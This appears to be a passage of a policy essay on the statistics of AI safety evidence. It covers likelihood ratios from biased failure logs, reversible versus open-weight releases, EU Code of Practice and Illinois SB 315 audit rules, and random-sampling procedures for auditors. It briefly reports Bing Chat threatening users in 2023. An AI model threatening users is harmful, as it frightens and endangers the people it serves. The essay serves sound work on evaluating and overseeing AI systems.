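The invented log contains 10,000 conversations, two of them failures. "Unsafe" means a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and "acceptable" means 1 in 10,000. If the log were a random sample, the likelihood ratio for "unsafe" would be 0.012, and the regulator should approve. If there is instead an even chance that failing conversations reached the log at one fifth of the normal rate, the ratio is 1.4, about 70 times too high for approval.

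An even chance of such under-logging is a pessimistic assumption, but any chance above about 0.5% raises the ratio above 0.02, which is enough to stop the approval. The developer would have to be about 99.5% sure that its log isn't missing most of its failures, and few developers could show that.

The prior odds matter just as much. Someone who gave "unsafe" a prior probability of only 1% would have a threshold of about 2 and would approve the system even with a ratio of 1.4. A developer that relies on such a low prior should explain its source. If it comes from earlier reports about the same log, the developer is counting that log twice.

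People can also disagree about L while agreeing about the evidence. Suppose the public bears most of the harm from an unsafe chatbot, and the developer expects to pay for a tenth of it through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer's L is then 5 instead of 50, and its threshold is 0.2. Evidence with a ratio of 0.05 would satisfy the developer but not a regulator who counts all the harm. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to set L, preferably before anyone sees the results.

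### Reversible and irreversible decisions

L depends heavily on whether the decision-maker can undo a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each week that people use an unsafe model does as much harm as wrongly delaying a safe one. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, notices the problem after five weeks and withdraws the model, L is 5. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't withdraw those copies. If people use them for two years, L is about 100.

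The table uses even prior odds and the log with two failures. The last column gives the highest chance of under-logging (logging at one fifth of the normal rate) at which approval would still be justified.

| L | Threshold | Does the log pass if it is a random sample? | Highest chance of under-logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 42% |
| 5 | 0.2 | Yes | 11% |
| 50 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.01 | No | None |

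The same log could therefore justify a release that the developer can reverse but not the publication of the weights.

L is low only if the developer notices the problem quickly. If the developer acts after a certain number of failures appear in its log, but the log records only a fifth of failures, it will take about 25 weeks to act instead of five. L then rises to 25 and the threshold falls to 0.04. Under-logging therefore weakens the evidence and raises the standard it has to meet.

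CSET suggests supplementing red-teaming with controlled releases to small groups, as software companies do in beta tests. This limits the harm from a mistake and shows how people use the system. But beta test volunteers are another convenience sample. A developer that offers early access to a random 2% of its customers learns more, though some will decline, and attackers may wait for the full release.

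Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if an AI medical assistant would have caught illnesses that doctors missed. Estimates of the harm from a wrong delay should include such cases, and including them lowers L.

### How much evidence policy should wait for

Under this rule, a release waits if the evidence of safety is too weak. Debates about laws often start from the opposite default, in which a new law waits until the evidence of danger is strong. A likelihood ratio of 1.4 would meet neither standard, so in such cases the outcome depends on the default. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their measures may be unnecessary or ineffective, and if they wait, they may leave people unprotected.

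Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote several people who would wait for evidence before regulating AI further. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants to keep existing rules until we understand AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, argues that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risks they address.

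There is a good case for this view. Strict rules are expensive and hard to repeal, and a legislature that acts on weak evidence may address the wrong danger. For example, it might mistake a red-team panel's 45% success rate for the rate at which a product harms its customers.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is itself biased, because researchers choose problems that were "not randomly selected". In sampling terms, published research covers a convenience sample of the risks. The selection has several causes:

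- Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily detect a model's openly hostile statements about a group, but not the subtler associations it makes.
- Unprecedented disasters leave no data beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.
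- Companies that regulation would affect pay for or carry out much of the research.

The Challenger example also has a small-sample problem. Even if the launches had been independent trials, nine successes would have given a 95% upper confidence bound of 28% on the chance of disaster per launch.

These causes mostly lead to too little evidence of harm. But some selection leads to too much, because a striking failure makes a better paper or news story than an uneventful test. The direction of the overall bias probably differs between risks and has to be argued for each.

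Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include government registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a system after release, and protection for whistleblowers.

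A government should impose a rule when the odds that an AI system is unsafe are at least the harm the rule would do if the system is safe, divided by the net harm it would prevent if the system is unsafe. Suppose a reporting duty would do 1 unit of harm if the system is safe and prevent 50 units if it is unsafe. The duty is worth imposing at odds of 1 to 50 or higher. A ban that would do 100 units of harm and prevent 200 requires odds of at least 1 to 2. The argument for process rules such as the reporting duty is therefore strong if reports lead to action. If nobody acts on the reports and the duty prevents only 2 units of harm, it requires the same odds as the ban.

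Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their proposals. The first is that the paperwork would burden developers. They reply that substantive rules usually cost more and that leading developers have already promised some of the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. The second objection is that the information will lead to stricter regulation or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that stricter measures were necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The second reply is convincing. Whether the first holds depends on the size of the company, although rules that apply only above a certain computing budget would spare most small ones.

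However, more documentation doesn't correct a biased sample. If a law requires developers to report known failures but not to look for others, it rewards those who don't look. Casper and colleagues see a similar incentive in existing law. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because opponents could use the documents in court. A duty to report therefore works better when developers must also measure failures and outsiders can check the measurements.

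Supporters of a high standard can reply that they never meant it to apply to gathering evidence. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* also calls for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, but they object that it gives regulators no particular role in these and sets goals too vague for anyone to know when they have been met. They also object that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties, though the article later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a reason to check the argument, but they don't show that it is wrong.

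The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Both want more testing and monitoring, and neither thinks weak evidence can justify just any rule. They differ mainly on whether governments should compel developers to produce better evidence, and on who should bear the risk until that evidence exists.

### What the European Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires model tests to have both internal and external validity.

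To show internal validity, a developer can use large enough samples and measure statistical power, among other things. To show external validity, it can document how the test setting differs from the real world and how varied the tests are. These steps would expose many of the problems with convenience samples. But the Code sets no minimum sample size or margin of error, and a developer can describe a difference between testing and use without estimating its effect on the failure rate.

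Before releasing a model, a developer has to justify why the risk is acceptable and allow a safety margin. The margin must reflect uncertainties such as how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A record like OpenAI's comparisons of its forecasts with real failure rates would help measure that accuracy. The developer also has to state the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update its report if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its tests. The Code lists irreversibility among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, which fits the higher value of L for irreversible decisions.

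The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These help the office interpret the results, but five examples are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if all five outputs were clean, the upper bound on that rate would be 45%. The office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further examples, which could be enough to check the developer's scoring.

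The Code requires monitoring after release and lists possible methods, including user feedback, incident forms, rewards for finding faults, and logging that protects privacy. Most of these depend on people choosing to report something, so they are poor guides to how often a failure happens. Logging could support an estimate of that rate if someone drew a random sample from the log.

The Code also gives some protection against selective publication. Developers have to give independent evaluators free access to a model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. A developer's disclosure procedure can't let the developer block these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, outside exceptional cases. Anthropic, by contrast, could veto METR's review altogether.

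CSET wants a standards body such as NIST, the American agency for measurement standards, to collect and publish best practices for AI testing. Agreed rules on sample sizes, clustering and grader error would make the Code's general terms easier to apply.

### What Illinois will audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and went further by requiring an independent audit every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

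Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as part of a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the EU in February 2025 and found that none fully required independent risk assessments.

The Illinois audit is narrower than such an assessment. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own safety framework. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* lists what a framework must address, including catastrophic risks, outside evaluations and the developer's internal use of its models.

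A developer could pass an audit of whether it followed its own safety framework even if its evidence was poor. If the framework promises a staff survey before each release, the auditor can confirm that the survey took place without showing that its 16 answers were enough. The audit would be much more useful if the framework promised a failure rate estimated from a random sample, with an upper bound and a stated threshold. The auditor could then check how the developer drew the sample, what it excluded, and whether its arithmetic was correct.

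### Who can draw a proper sample

A random sample of real use requires a sampling frame. When a developer runs its own chatbot, only the developer has one. A bank that builds an assistant on someone else's model may hold the only full record of its customers' conversations. If a developer publishes its model's weights, people can run copies privately, and nobody has a frame for all that use.

Current rules only partly solve this problem. Under the European Code, the AI Office can obtain random examples from a developer's tests, but these are not a sample of what customers do. Independent evaluators get the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, so they can run their own red-team panels. They could use that version as a positive control. But the Code doesn't promise them access to customers' conversations. In Illinois, an auditor may have a reason to examine logs if the developer's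 framework relies on them, but the public will get only a summary and a redacted report.

An outside auditor could draw a proper sample without owning the log. One possible procedure has four steps:

1. The developer assigns a number to every conversation in the period, including those it normally excludes, and gives the auditor the total.
2. The auditor picks numbers at random, after the developer can no longer change the list.
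3. Reviewers read the chosen conversations on the developer's premises, with personal details removed.
4. The auditor reports how many of the chosen conversations were missing or unreadable, and does not replace them with others.

The last step is essential for rare failures. If the auditor picks 2,000 conversations, 100 are missing and the other 1,900 contain no failure, the failure rate among the 2,000 could be anything from zero to 5%. That range is too wide to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations contain a failure. The auditor would need to sample conversations soon after they end, before users delete them, and users would have to allow this. Some will refuse for privacy reasons, which a developer should respect, so the auditor will still need to bound the failure rate in their conversations.

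### What to require before relying on a study

Kaur proposes a 22-entry template for any red-team test that finds no harm. It includes the exact counts, the correlation between trials, the testers' success rate on a system known to be unsafe, and the threshold, with the L and prior odds used to set it. Kaur also wants developers to register their sampling plan and decision criteria in advance, so they can't choose a convenient threshold afterwards.

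For a convenience sample, a reader also needs to know how units entered it. The table covers surveys, panels and logs. Its last column shows the entries for the log with two failures, and some of the further details there are invented.

| Item | What the study should state | Entry for the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The units, product and period that the claim is about | All customers' conversations next year |
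| Frame | The list or stream from which the sample came | Conversations stored in March |
| Route of entry | Every step between the population and the sample | The user opted in and did not delete the conversation |
| Exclusions | What the analysts removed, and how much | Conversations with attachments, 12% of the total |
| Numerator and denominator | Exact counts of the same unit | 2 failing conversations out of 10,000 |
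| Clustering | The number of people or templates, and the correlation within each | 2,500 users with four conversations each; a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of about 7,700 |
| Grader error | Missed failures and false alarms, checked on random samples | People found no missed failure in 400 unflagged conversations, which still allows a rate of 0.75% |
| Assumed direction of bias | Whether failures were more or less likely to enter, and why | Less likely, because annoyed users delete conversations |
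| Claim supported | The strongest claim that survives the entries above | The failure can happen; the log does not show that it is rarer than 1 in 1,000 |

The entry for grader error shows why a developer should give counts instead of writing that it "validated" the grader. Even after a check on 400 conversations, the grader could be missing seven failures in every 1,000 unflagged conversations, far more than the rate in dispute.

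The importance of a blank entry depends on the claim. A report of one reproduced failure can omit most of the table if it identifies the system and shows that the failure was genuine, but a claim that failures are rare needs every row. If the table omits how cases entered the sample, there is no basis for arguing which way the sample is biased, and the decision-maker should allow for the possibility that failures are missing from it.

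### When to commission a random sample instead

If the table leaves the decision in doubt, a regulator can ask for a random sample before deciding. This is worthwhile if some possible result would change the decision and the sample costs less than it is expected to save.

After the log with two failures, the odds of "unsafe" are 1.4 to 1, and with an L of 50 the regulator should delay. This delay has a 42% chance of being a mistake. The table shows how random samples of different sizes would help, assuming that reviewers see conversations before users can delete them and recognise every failure. The savings are a share of the cost of a wrong delay, before subtracting the cost of the review.

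| Conversations reviewed | Most failures that allow approval | Chance of approval if acceptable | Chance of approval if unsafe | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No result is good enough | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 61% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 92% | 0.3% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 98% | Under 0.01% | 41% |

A sample of 1,000 would waste money, because even a clean result would leave the odds of "unsafe" too high for approval. The regulator needs at least 4,700 conversations for any result to justify approval. If a wrong delay costs $1 million, reviewing 10,000 conversations is worth up to about $310,000, or $31 each. Reviewing another 10,000 adds only about $105,000. Any extra delay from the review reduces these savings.

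The row for 10,000 conversations also shows how much the selection method matters. Two failures in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations would justify approval, but two failures in the log did not.

A small sample is enough for common failures. If "unsafe" meant 1 in 100 and "acceptable" meant 1 in 1,000, about 1,000 conversations would be as useful as 10,000 are here. For failures as rare as 1 in a million, a simple random sample would have to be impractically large, so an audit stratified by automatic flags is the better choice.

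A random sample is unnecessary if the system passes on existing evidence that is biased against it. For attacks that nobody has tried yet, the regulator should spend the money on a new red-team panel and a positive control rather than on a random sample.
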